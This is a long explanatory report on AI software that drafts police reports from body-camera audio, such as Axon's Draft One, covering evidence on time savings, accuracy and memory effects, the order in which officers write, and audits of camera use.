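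The logarithmic comparison avoids this problem by keeping every report and comparing times as ratios. Halving the time on a 20-minute report counts as much as halving it on a 20-hour one, so a few extreme cases can't dominate the result. On this scale, the software made reports about 2% faster, with a range from 20% faster to 20% slower. That range rules out cuts of 42%, 65% and 82% on a typical report, but not a saving of up to a fifth, or about nine minutes out of 43. The researchers had not planned this comparison either, but it doesn't rely on a cut-off. In their other check, they compared how each group's times changed over a full year, using 6,084 reports, and also found no significant effect.

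Those 6,084 reports can also be used to estimate roughly how much time there was to save. They come to about 1.4 per officer per week, or about 75 minutes at the department's past average of 55 minutes each, which is 3% of a 40-hour week. Follow-up reports and other paperwork would add to that, but software that wrote every one of these reports instantly would free far less than a fifth of the day. Saving nine minutes on each of six reports a month would give an officer a little under an hour, for the $65 per officer that Grover Beach would have paid.

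### Where the time went

Draft One wrote only the narrative of a police report, so officers still had to fill in separate entries for each person they spoke to and each item they collected. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, so the software saved them less typing. They also had to delete irrelevant details from its drafts, correct mistakes and add what was missing. "It was just easier to type the report themselves," Barter said in a Forbes article quoted by Techdirt.

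Suppose the narrative normally takes Ruiz 20 minutes of a 50-minute report. If the software drafts it in one minute and Ruiz spends 13 minutes checking the draft and adding the smell of alcohol and the hole in the door, Ruiz saves six minutes. That cuts the time spent on the narrative by 30%, but the time spent on the whole report by only 12%. This is about the largest saving that the under-four-hours comparison allows.

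The trial ran in one city for six weeks. Half the officers had been in the job for three and a half years or less, and all the officers using the software were new to it. They might have become faster with practice, or checked less. Adams warned KQED against giving the result too much weight, since it came from "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". Anchorage police also found no significant time saving in their own trial.

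### Officers who felt faster

After the trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed the patrol officers and their supervisors (*Writing at the speed of hype*, 2025). Of the officers who had used the software, 48% said it saved them time. Officers generally liked the idea of AI-assisted reports, but those who had used the software rated its speed, usefulness and effect on quality no differently from those who had not.

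In RTI International's podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, Adams attributes the belief in time savings to confirmation bias and warns police chiefs not to be surprised if their staff love a tool that saves no time. The ACLU suggests another explanation, that correcting a machine's text feels quicker because it is more interesting than writing from scratch.

However, the trial compared group averages, so it doesn't show that each of these officers was wrong. If half the officers saved five minutes per report and the other half lost five, the average change would be zero, but half would be right to say they were faster. A department could find out which officers the software helps by comparing each officer's report times before and after getting it, and might then license it only for those officers.

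Supervisors were more impressed than the officers. They noticed improvements in the quality and completeness of reports and in how efficiently officers wrote them. But supervisors in a department testing new software may well know which officers have it, and may expect their reports to be better.

### Ninety-two supervisors and eighty reports

Better reports could justify buying the software even if they took just as long to write. Adams suggested to KQED that supervisors might send better reports back for correction less often, which would save time that the Manchester study didn't measure.

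Axon (2024) tested the quality of 120 narratives, 60 written by officers alone and 60 that officers had edited from Draft One. The reviewers were 24 outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion. Each expert read ten narratives without knowing which kind they were, and two experts read each narrative. The Draft One narratives scored better on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The experts did not rate accuracy, so a report that wrongly recorded Hale as denying that Cole hit her could score well on all five qualities.

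Adams et al. did examine accuracy in an independent experiment. They took 80 reports from a randomized trial, 20 of which involved Draft One, and recruited 92 reviewers who were sergeants or above and had spent an average of 21.8 years approving police reports. The reviewers made 354 evaluations, an average of 4.4 per report, without knowing which reports involved AI.

The reviewers rated the two kinds of report about equally overall, and their guesses about which reports used AI were no better than chance. They approved about 22% of each kind, so the software would not have reduced the number of reports sent back. A computer analysis found the AI-assisted reports harder to read, with more complex language. Reviewers also rated them lower on accuracy (p = .038). If the software had no effect on the ratings, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100.

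The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because accuracy was one of six ratings. If the software affected none of them and the ratings were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value of .038 or lower is 1 − 0.962⁶, or about 21%. A common correction for multiple comparisons divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, which gives .008 here, and the accuracy result doesn't meet it. The result would be stronger evidence if the researchers had singled out accuracy before they saw the ratings. They would have had good reason to, since accuracy matters more than grammar in a document that can send someone to prison.

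The researchers' second argument is that all six ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports. If each rating were equally likely to be higher or lower, all six would point the same way only 2 times in 64, a probability of .031. But that calculation assumes the ratings are independent, and the same people gave all six to the same reports. A reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on everything, and if the ratings are strongly linked, six lower scores are little more evidence than one.

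The size of the difference is also uncertain. Adams estimates that the software moves a report from about the 50th percentile for accuracy to the 36th. The plausible range, calculated from the p-value, runs from the 49th percentile, a drop too small to notice, to about the 24th. Only 20 of the reports used AI, so a few bad ones could account for much of the gap.

The experiment measured how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, which may differ from how accurate it was. A sergeant reading that Hale denied being hit would have no reason to doubt it, since victims often deny it. A clumsy but truthful sentence might look less accurate. Checking the reports against the recordings would show how accurate they were, including those that officers wrote unaided, which also contain mistakes.

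Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them just as often. These experienced police managers could not tell which reports involved the software, though the ACLU takes the accuracy ratings as a sign that such managers are not fooled by it. The experiment gives departments little reason for confidence that a sergeant's approval will catch missing details such as Hale's silence.

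### Errors that someone caught

The best-known error is still the frog from Heber City. The sergeant who described it said this was when the police "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports".

*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts a more plausible error, which Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the body-camera footage she said that there were no threats. An officer noticed because they were trying the software on a past case and compared the draft with the recording. In a live case, the false sentence could have affected a decision about bail or charges.

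In East Palo Alto, California, an officer interviewed a 14-year-old girl in Spanish after her father had allegedly struck or pushed her boyfriend. Draft One, which understood only English, made mistakes, including about who was speaking and who was related to whom. The officer told KQED that such mistakes were small and easy to correct, which is true for someone who was there an hour earlier. But a prosecutor who had only the report could be badly misled in this case by an error about who was related to whom.

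Axon's form-filling tool, Form One, has also had trouble. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested it for seven months, and some officers complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly on the recording. One officer said that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the product, so the final version may do better. Manchester's officers lost much of their time to data entry, so Form One is aimed at the right problem, but correcting a wrong number plate takes more work than filling in a blank field.

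These cases show what kinds of errors occur, but not how often. By Axon's count, departments used Draft One for 100,000 reports in its first year, and reporters have described a handful of mistakes. Most errors probably go unnoticed, because finding one usually requires comparing the report with the recording. News stories also do not cover the errors that officers make without AI.

A department could estimate its error rate by checking a random sample of reports against the footage. If it checked 100 and found no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 300 bad reports a year in a department that files 10,000. Comparing the software with officers takes a larger sample. If 5% of ordinary reports contain a serious error, the department would need to check about 430 reports from each group to find out whether the software doubles that rate, or more if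 a few officers wrote most of the reports. Manchester's trial produced nearly that many reports, and checking them would have taken much more work than reading timestamps.

### Witness statements and medical notes

British police have tried AI on a more delicate document, the witness statement. Officers in Hertfordshire, north of London, interview some domestic abuse victims by video call, and a tool called ADA turns the audio into a draft statement and other documents. DESIblitz, an online magazine, relays the claim that the tool would save officers an hour a day. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) assessed the tool's first version for the Open University. According to the university's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, the AI statements were less readable on average than officers' own, and the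 tool sometimes invented content. Adams, in a summary of the research that the ACLU quotes, says that the evaluation found an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident.

Invention is even less acceptable in a witness statement than in a police report, because the statement is supposed to be the witness's own account. ADA's developers were already working on a second version when the evaluation came out, so the evaluation's results may not apply to the current tool.

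In June 2026 police forces across England and Wales had to stop using AI for court statements and some other criminal justice tasks because officials feared that inaccurate text could compromise cases, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. That month the National Police Chiefs' Council launched PoliceAI, a centre with about 50 staff and £75 million over three years to identify, test and roll out AI tools for all 43 forces, according to NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. This funding settles who pays for testing, which American departments have not managed to do. But the centre also has to deliver savings, so it would have to be willing to publish results that undermine its own rollout.

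The closest equivalent to Draft One is the AI scribe, medical software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Rotenstein and colleagues found in 2026 that scribes saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, or under 3% of the time, according to Adams's summary. After-hours work did not fall, and the clinicians had volunteered, so they may have been keener than most. Still, even a small saving is more than the Manchester study detected, and it suggests that drafting software can help people whose main paperwork is prose.

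In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases on a ten-point scale, where 5 matched the standard of their own reports. The drafts averaged 4.86, which is about as good, but the physicians reported no significant time savings. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox" because a doctor who must answer for a document has to check all of it, even if it turns out to be correct. Police officers are in the same position when they sign a report under penalty of perjury. The study was very small, however, and relied on the physicians' impressions of time saved rather than measurements.

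### Newer models and older evidence

Most of these tests used software that is now out of date. Draft One ran on GPT-4 during the Manchester trial, and the Hertfordshire evaluation covered ADA's first version. Adams says on the RTI podcast that a "first generation" of language models failed to deliver the expected efficiencies, and that other agencies have since seen the same result as Manchester with Draft One. Defenders of the software can fairly say that models have improved greatly since 2024 and that a trial today might have a different result.

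Better models should reduce some of the work that took up Manchester's time. More accurate speech recognition would confuse the names Cole and Hale less often, and a system that could tell a film's soundtrack from a conversation would not put a frog from the film in a report. Support for Spanish would have helped in East Palo Alto. But a system that works only from sound would still miss anything nobody said aloud, and officers would have to fill in the rest of the form.

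How long an officer spends checking a draft depends on how much they trust it. Fradella and White report that officers testing Draft One in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative, so the accuracy of the rest depended largely on how carefully they read it. Reading a 500-word draft takes two or three minutes, but checking it against a 30-minute recording takes at least half an hour unless the software links each sentence to the right moment in the footage. If officers become much faster with a newer version, the department should find out whether the drafts contain fewer errors or the officers are checking less carefully. Memory isn't an independent check, since Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* that errors in an AI report can distort an officer's memory.

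The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet settle whether newer models have closed the gap. Mustafa and Husain still found unsupported events in descriptions from the best system they tested, but they did not test Axon's. The Australian error came to light in October. Fradella and White, writing in December, call the early evidence unpromising, but they still cite the Manchester trial from 2024 as evidence on speed. Adams says "not a single independent evaluation" supports what vendors tell police departments. He helped write the two most important American evaluations, which together cover a few hundred reports.

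Tests of drafting software may go out of date sooner than tests of cameras. A camera bought in 2014 still recorded much the same things in 2016, so a trial of it stayed relevant for years. Axon can replace the model behind Draft One without changing a department's equipment, so the tool officers use in the spring may not be the one the department tested the previous autumn. A new version could write better prose but be worse at telling speakers apart.

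A department can test each update by doing what the Australian officer did on a larger scale, since repeating a randomized trial every time would be impractical. It could choose 50 recordings from closed cases, including noisy scenes, interviews in Spanish and a few silences like Hale's, and have two people agree on what happened in each. It would then run every new version on the same 50 and count the false statements and omissions. The test would take a few days to set up and much less time to repeat. It would measure only the software's first drafts, so the department would still need to check a sample of finished reports to see what officers had corrected. The department could write the test into its contract, with the right to keep the old version or stop paying if the new one does worse.

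## Deciding what an officer sees before writing

An officer who corrects an AI draft relies on memory, and reading the draft may already have changed that memory. Police departments faced a similar problem with cameras, and for more than a decade they have argued over pre-report viewing, the practice of letting officers watch their footage before they write about an incident.

### Watch first or report first

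In 2014 PERF, the police chiefs' organisation, recommended watching footage first because it helps officers remember, a recording is often more accurate than the memory of someone under stress, and a jury may doubt an officer whose report conflicts with the video. *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025) reports that some officers want to watch first for that last reason. Police unions have generally supported watching first. Police and prosecution leaders consulted for the Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident* added that officers who could not see their footage might stop trusting the cameras and, in extreme cases, leave them off.

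Upturn's 2017 report *The Illusion of Accuracy* argued that unrestricted viewing makes officers' reports less accurate and destroys their value as independent evidence. ACLU's *Should Officers Be Permitted to View Body Camera Footage* took the same side, and noted that the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department made deputies in its jails report before they saw any video. One worry is that viewing helps officers lie. An officer who sees that the camera missed a punch can leave the punch out of the report. Another might spot a gun in the footage that they never noticed at the time, then give it as the reason for shooting. The other worry is that viewing can change honest officers' memories without their knowing it.

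The officer's own perception matters because Graham v. Connor, a 1989 Supreme Court decision, requires courts to judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight. Suppose Officer Ruiz, on the invented call to Hale and Cole's flat, had grabbed Cole's arm after mistaking a phone for a knife. The video would show a phone. If Ruiz watched it before writing, the report might never mention that Ruiz thought the phone was a knife, which was the only reason for the force.

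Departments have moved towards having officers report before watching footage, but only for serious incidents. Among agencies that received federal camera grants in 2015, 95% let officers watch before making a statement about a shooting or other critical incident, compared with 71% of those funded in 2020. PERF switched to recommending reporting first in 2023, but 56% of the 156 members it surveyed that year still allowed watching first. The Major Cities Chiefs Association recommended watching first in May 2024. State laws also conflict. Florida requires agencies to let officers watch before writing any report. Illinois allowed this in 2015 but banned it in 2021 for shootings, other force that is deadly or causes serious injury, and reports ordered in misconduct investigations. Policy makers and researchers were still debating the question, according to *Police recruits' perceptions of the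 utility of viewing body-worn camera footage* (Deck, Porter and colleagues, 2025).

Routine reports caused much less argument. Between 89% and 99% of the grant-funded agencies let officers use footage for those, depending on the year.

### What the experiments measured

Most experiments support PERF's first claim, that footage makes reports more accurate as accounts of the event. In the largest one the Department of Justice describes, Boivin and Gendron put 362 police recruits through a simulated use-of-force incident. Half wore cameras, and about 90 of those could watch their footage before writing, which reduced factual errors. In another study, 11 officers wrote reports from memory, then watched the footage and corrected an average of nine errors each, about one of them major. In a third study, of 51 officers, watching first added detail but did not significantly change accuracy.

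Vredeveldt and Kesteloo's *Allow officers to watch BWC footage after writing an initial report* describes a field experiment in which about 100 Dutch officers took part in a staged arrest in pairs. Some wrote their reports before watching the body camera footage and some after, and the two groups' reports did not differ significantly in detail or accuracy. When the officers who had written first watched the footage and revised their reports, the reports became more detailed and more accurate.

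*Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020) reports an experiment with 97 students in Sydney that looked more closely at what people lose. The students wore a virtual-reality headset and a simulated chest camera during a scene in which thieves robbed a woman in a bar. A week later, half of them wrote a statement. Some students from each half then watched their own camera's footage, while the others watched part of a nature documentary. Finally, the students who had already written a statement revised it, and the rest wrote their first. The table gives the averages for the final statements.

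| Students | Correct details | Wrong details | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote first, then watched the footage | 42.3 | 0.8 | 98.0% |
| Watched the footage, then wrote | 47.1 | 1.0 | 97.4% |
| Wrote first, no footage | 29.0 | 3.5 | 89.3% |
| Wrote once, no footage | 29.1 | 2.9 | 90.9% |

The footage increased the number of correct details by about half and removed most of the errors. But the camera missed some of what the students saw, because their heads pointed an average of 38 degrees away from their chests. Details from outside the frame made up 8% of the correct details in statements written without the footage, and 4% with it. Much of that drop reflects the larger total, since the number of these details fell only from about 2.3 of 29 to about 1.8 of 45. The better evidence comes from students who had already written a statement. After watching the footage, they deleted an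 average of 2.3 true details, which the researchers traced to things the camera had not recorded. Those who saw the documentary deleted almost none. The number varied widely between students, so a few probably did most of the deleting.

Only one study in the department's review directly tested how watching footage affects police officers' memories. The cognitive scientist Kathy Pezdek and two colleagues put 61 officers through two scenarios in a shooting simulator, questioned them immediately, and questioned them again after some had watched the footage of one scenario. Watching made their answers more accurate overall. It also led them to drop things they had first remembered, add things they had not mentioned, and remember their own state of mind differently. Watching several times did not improve accuracy further.

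Grady, Butler and Loftus suggested in 2016 that footage might have this effect through retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling one part of an event can make the rest harder to recall. An officer who watches the footage may describe a suspect's face better but forget the car parked outside the frame. The three also argued that a report matching the video can be less accurate about what the officer perceived, which is what matters under Graham v. Connor.

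The experiments therefore support both sides, depending on whether a report should describe the event or the officer's perception of it. They provide little evidence about lying. The participants had hurt nobody and faced no investigation, so they had no reason to fit their accounts to the video.

### A first statement, then a supplement

A department can have both kinds of accuracy if the officer gives an account before watching the footage and adds to it afterwards. Pezdek (2023), in *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers*, recommended this to San Francisco's police for incidents involving force. An interviewer takes a thorough account within 24 hours, using questions that do not suggest answers. The officer then watches the footage and may revise the account. The department keeps both versions, with the changes marked.

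Pezdek compares the officer's memory and the footage to a fingerprint and a DNA sample from a murder scene. If someone tells the fingerprint examiner that the suspect's DNA was found there, the examiner's opinion no longer counts as separate evidence. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo also want officers to give the timestamp in the footage that prompted each change to their first account. That account must be kept, because students in the Sydney experiment who wrote first later deleted off-camera details from their final statements.

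Portland, Oregon, has used a version of this procedure for serious force, with investigators interviewing the officer before and after the officer watches the footage. Anchorage requires officers to write their account of any force before watching. The city's police department and police union took so long to agree on the camera policy that the cameras were still not in use in May 2023, more than two years after voters approved a $1.8 million annual tax increase for cameras and other police technology.

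The procedure takes longer and creates written inconsistencies that a defence lawyer can read aloud. Pezdek replies that memory never works like a camera, so a statement that matches the footage perfectly should arouse suspicion. The psychology is sound, but a juror unfamiliar with it may still conclude that the officer lied. An officer who fears that could keep the first statement vague. The Department of Justice rejected only a complete ban on viewing the footage. It listed both watching first and reporting first as best practices and left agencies to choose.

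### A draft supplies the words as well

The ACLU's argument against AI drafting extends the argument against letting officers watch the video before writing. An incident with a camera present normally yields two pieces of evidence, the video and the officer's memory. If software writes the report from the video's audio, Stanley argues, the only evidence left is the video and a summary of it, and the summary can reshape the officer's memory. An AI draft could also help an officer justify an unlawful search after the fact, because the microphone might pick up an incriminating remark that the officer never heard and the draft could include it as though the officer had.

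Officers who watch footage still have to choose their own words. After watching the recording from the flat, Ruiz would have to decide how to describe Hale's silence. An AI draft would supply a description, perhaps "Hale denied that Cole had hit her", within a first-person account already in a sensible order. In the viewing experiments, accuracy also improved largely because the footage was a true record of what it showed, whereas a draft repeats the transcript's errors and may add others. Ruiz then signs that the text matches "my recollection", even though Ruiz formed that recollection partly by reading the text.

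A draft made from sound contains no pictures, so it should interfere less than footage with an officer's memory of what they saw, though it could influence more reports. Nearly every department lets officers watch their footage for routine reports, but an officer may do so for only a few and write the rest from memory. Everyone who uses a drafting tool reads its draft every time. Routine reports are also the ones for which nobody else is likely to check the video.

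Rules about viewing recordings may not cover AI drafts made from them. For certain listed incidents, Illinois forbids officers to "have access to or review" recordings before they finish their reports, and a judge could well treat reading a draft made from a recording as access. Anchorage's rule tells officers to complete the force narrative "prior to watching their video", so an officer who read a draft without watching the video would arguably comply. A department that wants the officer's own account first should say that its rule covers drafts and transcripts as well as video.

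### What a wrong draft does to memory

Spearing and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false information, then took memory tests and gave their views of the incident. The false information made their memories significantly worse and changed how they saw the incident, especially among those who identified strongly with the police.

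The researchers also tested two safeguards: asking people to look for errors in the report and showing them the body-camera footage. The journal article calls these "largely effective". *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), a conference presentation of the same work, says they gave "partial protection". Both descriptions fit safeguards that reduced the harm but did not remove it.

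The participants had only read about the incident, and they waited a day before seeing the report. Ruiz stood in the flat and can open a draft within minutes, so Ruiz's memory should be harder to change than theirs. But the participants who looked for errors did so because the study told them to, and an officer at the end of a shift has good reason to skim. The experiment also tested false statements, while many of a draft's faults are omissions. Someone looking for errors might notice a wrong name but not that the draft leaves out six seconds of silence.

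Footage is also an imperfect check on a written account. Discover's *Even With Police Body Cam Footage, Witnesses Can Be Misled* describes research in which falsified police reports changed what people remembered seeing in body-camera video. If Ruiz reads that Hale denied the assault and then plays the recording, Ruiz may mistake Cole's voice for Hale's. Watching the recording first would avoid that risk but bring back the problems with pre-report viewing.

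### What the built-in checks can show

Draft One has four checks meant to make officers read what they sign. Each produces some evidence that an officer did something to the text, but none shows that the officer compared it with an independent memory.

If a report has no [INSERT] brackets left, the officer has filled or deleted each gap the software marked. This doesn't show whether the sentences in between are accurate or whether the software missed other gaps. The brackets also draw the officer's attention to the marked gaps, and an officer who has filled them in may feel that the report is complete.

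**Planted errors.** The planted sentences are deliberately absurd. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to consist of highly trained squirrels. The errors appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the editing window, so an officer who has read the preview carefully still has to look again. Removing them shows that the officer at least skimmed the text, but an officer can spot errors this absurd without remembering the call. Axon's chief executive conceded in 2024, in remarks that Stanley quotes, that most agencies did not want the feature.

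Plausible planted errors, such as a car of the wrong colour, would test memory better, but they would also expose officers to the kind of false detail that distorted memories in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues. A department could use them more safely in training, with recordings of closed cases.

A department can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in an AI-generated draft, or merely warn those who change fewer. Moved words count as changes, so at the lowest setting an officer could meet the requirement for a 400-word draft by moving a 40-word passage to another paragraph. Deleting planted errors or the text of an [INSERT] statement does not count, but writing something in place of the statement does, which gives officers credit for filling gaps. The minimum is the same however good the draft is, so an officer who needs to correct only five words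 of that 400-word draft must change 35 more.

When officers sign the acknowledgement, they also declare that they have reviewed the report "in detail" and made any necessary edits. The signature makes them responsible for the report and could matter in a perjury case, but it cannot prove that they read every line. Departments can reword the statement, and one that wanted better evidence could ask officers to declare whether they wrote or dictated their own account before seeing the draft. California requires officers to vouch for the facts in the report, but that does not show whether they gave their own account first either.

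A permission setting elsewhere in the system can weaken all four. When an administrator creates a new role in Axon's evidence system, its members cannot watch recordings until someone grants them permission, but if Draft One is on, they can still read transcripts and generate drafts. An officer in such a role can check a draft only against the transcript, which may be the source of the draft's errors. Supervisors are unlikely to catch those errors later, since in testing they could not tell AI-assisted reports from others. A department should therefore check this setting before it relies on officers to catch mistakes.

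### Four ways to write up one call

The officer can write, speak or read first, and a department can choose the order. The table applies four orders to Ruiz's call, using the earlier assumption that the narrative takes Ruiz 20 minutes unaided or 14 with a draft. All the times are illustrative, and none includes watching the footage, which would add at least the length of the recording.

| Order of work | Minutes on the narrative | Ruiz's account from before any draft |
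|---|---|---|
| Write, then draft | 29 (20 to write, 1 to draft, 8 to compare) | A full written narrative |
| Narrate, then draft | 15 (3 to speak, 1 to draft, 11 to check) | A spoken account, if the department keeps it |
| Draft, then edit | 14 (1 to draft, 13 to check) | None |
| No draft | 20 | The report itself |

**Write, then draft.** Ruiz first writes that Hale looked at Cole and said nothing, and that Cole answered for her. The software then produces a draft in which Hale denied it. Ruiz sees the conflict, plays that part of the recording and keeps the first version, with a note of what the check showed. The draft might also remind Ruiz of the support line number, which the first version left out. This approach applies the compromise from the camera debate to text, and it gives a court the best evidence. However, it takes nine minutes longer than writing without software, so a department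 would be paying for a licence that slows its officers down. Limiting the first version to a short statement of the disputed facts might cut the time for that step from 20 minutes to six, making the total about the same as writing unaided.

In the narrate-then-draft approach, Ruiz speaks for three minutes before reading anything, and the software turns that account and the transcript into prose. The draft includes the silence, the pointing and the smell of alcohol if Ruiz mentions them. Stanley suggests a stricter version as a safer use of the technology, in which officers would record a spoken account, software would transcribe and lightly tidy it, and the department would keep the audio. Manchester's second tool, PoliceNarratives.AI, follows a similar order.

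Draft One can do something similar, with two drawbacks. Its suggested details appear on the same screen where the officer dictates, so they may shape the account. It also keeps no copy of the narration, only a log entry showing that the officer supplied some. Ruiz can avoid both by describing the call aloud before switching off the camera, as Axon advises, which keeps the account in the recording. Ruiz should do this out of earshot of Hale and Cole, because saying in front of Cole that Hale seemed afraid to answer could put Hale in danger.

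**Editing an AI draft** is the fastest order on these assumptions, by a minute. Ruiz reads in the draft that Hale denied being hit, and may or may not remember that Cole said it. If Ruiz misses the mistake, there is no earlier account to correct it, and Ruiz may testify to Hale's denial in good faith. This order is easiest to justify when little in the report depends on the officer's perception, as when the owner of a stolen bicycle gives the details clearly on the recording. A transcript may then be more reliable than an officer's notes.

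With no draft, Ruiz writes from memory, and could also forget Hale's silence or confuse who said what. But the errors would at least be Ruiz's own, and the footage would remain a separate source to check them against. Writing may also have a benefit that a time trial does not measure. Stanley cites the law professor Andrew Ferguson's argument that having to write down the reasons for a stop or a search reminds officers of the legal limits on their power. This is plausible, but officers who fill in templates already skip some of this thinking.

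Narrating first takes an extra minute but records what the officer remembered, so it is the better default wherever a department allows drafts. For force, arrests and calls where people's accounts conflict, the camera experiments support having the officer write a statement first. A department that can't spare the time should have officers write those reports without a draft. Ruiz's call would fall in that group even though nobody was arrested. Axon's default settings would let the software draft the report, but an administrator can tick a box to block drafts for domestic disputes.

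## Keeping the records needed to check compliance

A police department can tell officers to give their own account of a call before they read an AI draft, but it can't check whether they do without a record of each step. Departments had the same problem with a much simpler rule requiring officers to switch on their cameras.

### How often officers recorded

A video archive contains only the recordings that officers made, so measuring how often they turn on their cameras when required takes a separate list of the occasions when they should have recorded. For its *Performance Audit* (2018), the Atlanta City Auditor's Office compared 525,977 calls dispatched by the 911 centre with the videos from the same seven months and found a match for only a third of the calls. Police staff had expected about 80% rather than all of the calls to match, because callers sometimes cancel and some calls, such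 as a cat in a tree, need no police action.

San Diego's Office of the City Auditor, in *Performance Audit of SDPD's Use and Management of Body Cameras* (2022), and New York's comptroller, in *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025), also worked from dispatches. Peterson and Lawrence (2024) analysed more than a million calls answered and encounters started by Milwaukee officers. Philadelphia's Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2025), an independent civilian agency, drew a random sample of vehicle stops in the 24th District. It then sampled a wider range of incidents in the 22nd (2026).

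| Department | What the reviewers counted | Share with video |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 2017–18 | Dispatched calls | 33% |
| Atlanta, 2024 | Dispatched calls | 88% |
| San Diego, 2020–21 | Officers sent to incidents that ended in an arrest | 71% |
| New York, 2025 audit | 911 dispatches | 64% |
| Milwaukee, 2024 study | Officers answering calls for service | 41.5% |
| Philadelphia, 24th District, 2025 | Vehicle stops | 88% |
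| Philadelphia, 22nd District, 2025 | Incidents that required recording | 28% |

The percentages are hard to compare because the reviewers counted different things. In San Diego, 29% of officers sent to incidents that ended in an arrest had no video, but only about 4% of enforcement encounters had no video from any officer. A colleague had usually recorded the incident, though that camera may have been pointing the other way. In the 22nd District, officers most often left calls to investigate premises unrecorded, a category that includes domestic incidents like the invented one at Hale and Cole's flat.

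Many recordings were also incomplete. New York officers started recording late or stopped early in 18% of the 7,797 videos auditors reviewed. In San Diego, 30% of the videos began after the officer had arrived and 38% ended before the incident appeared to be over. Even in incidents involving serious force, 22% of Los Angeles officers switched on their cameras late or not at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* (2021). A drafting tool that works from an incomplete recording has no evidence of what happened in the missing minutes.

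### Rules, sensors and penalties

Phoenix police officers recorded about 40% of incidents when they had to turn on their body cameras after arriving. When the department instead required them to turn the cameras on while still on the way, the figure rose to about 73%. One of the researchers who studied the change put the figure at about 90% by 2022, according to Hahne (2022), in *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation*.

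Atlanta also introduced newer cameras that start automatically when an officer draws a gun or turns on a car's lights or siren within 30 feet, according to *Atlanta police are better at using body cameras* (Bunch, 2025). It is unclear how much of the increase from 33% to 88% came from the sensors, because between the two audits the department also gave cameras to every patrol zone, clarified which officers must record and told supervisors to check samples. Officers started and stopped their cameras properly in 79% of the sampled videos, according to the Atlanta City Auditor's Office's *Performance Audit* (2025). Automatic activation would also do little for Officer Ruiz, who walks up to a flat with no siren on and no gun drawn.

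Officers who failed to record seldom faced a serious penalty. San Antonio police reviewed 256 alleged camera violations between June 2018 and June 2021 and suspended an officer for a day or more in 42, according to the San Antonio Current. KSAT's *SAPD officers accused of body camera violations suspended less than 20 percent* (2021) adds that the suspensions often covered other offences too or lasted only a few days. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police disciplined 11 officers in a year for not using their cameras, two of them twice, WCNC reports.

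Discipline depends on someone noticing the violation. A Cleveland officer failed to upload video from 37 incidents, and the officer's sergeant missed every one, although the department had already put the officer in a programme for officers showing early signs of trouble. An official told WYSU (2023) that nobody was completing the audit reports the policy required, so officers were in effect on an honour system. The public learns even less about violations. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that journalists in Utah sent nearly 170 records requests to 48 agencies over a year to obtain a few dozen disciplinary records, including a dismissal notice to an officer for a "pervasive pattern of policy violations".

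A missing recording can help the officer who failed to make it. In Suffolk County, New York, a human rights panel disagreed with police investigators who had closed complaints as unsubstantiated because video or sound was missing. The investigators have since agreed to treat failure to record as misconduct in its own right, according to Newsday.

### Footage that nobody watched

Axon's store of police footage grew from about 6 terabytes in 2016 to more than 100 petabytes by 2024, enough for over 5,000 years of high-definition video, according to ProPublica. Anthony Tassone claimed in MPR News' *Most police body camera footage goes unseen; AI is changing that* (2023) that most departments watch less than 1% of their footage. He has an interest in a low figure because his company, Truleo, sells software that reviews footage, but independent auditors in Atlanta also found that little footage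 was reviewed. Supervisors there had viewed 2% of the videos, and the administrator in charge of compliance had viewed 1,325 of more than 490,000.

Supervisors in Los Angeles believed that separate inspection teams were responsible for routine checks, according to an internal report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Internal LAPD reports show body camera misuse more widespread than chief alleges* (2023). New York required its sergeants to review five randomly chosen videos a month and fill in a worksheet, but when the comptroller's auditors asked for 165 months of worksheets, the police could not produce 87 of them. In response to its first audit, Atlanta had each zone check 25 recordings every two weeks. By the second audit, more than 30% of the review forms were missing.

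Departments also delete footage, on dates that depend on how officers label it. Georgia requires police to keep recordings for at least 180 days, or 30 months if they show an arrest, a detention, a road accident or a use of force, or are part of a criminal investigation. Atlanta's officers chose a category for each video, and the system used it to set the deletion date. An audit sampled 150 videos and found that officers had chosen the wrong category for 22, including one that showed a use of force. During the audit, the department began keeping all videos for at least five years. This takes more storage, but a wrong label now does much less damage.

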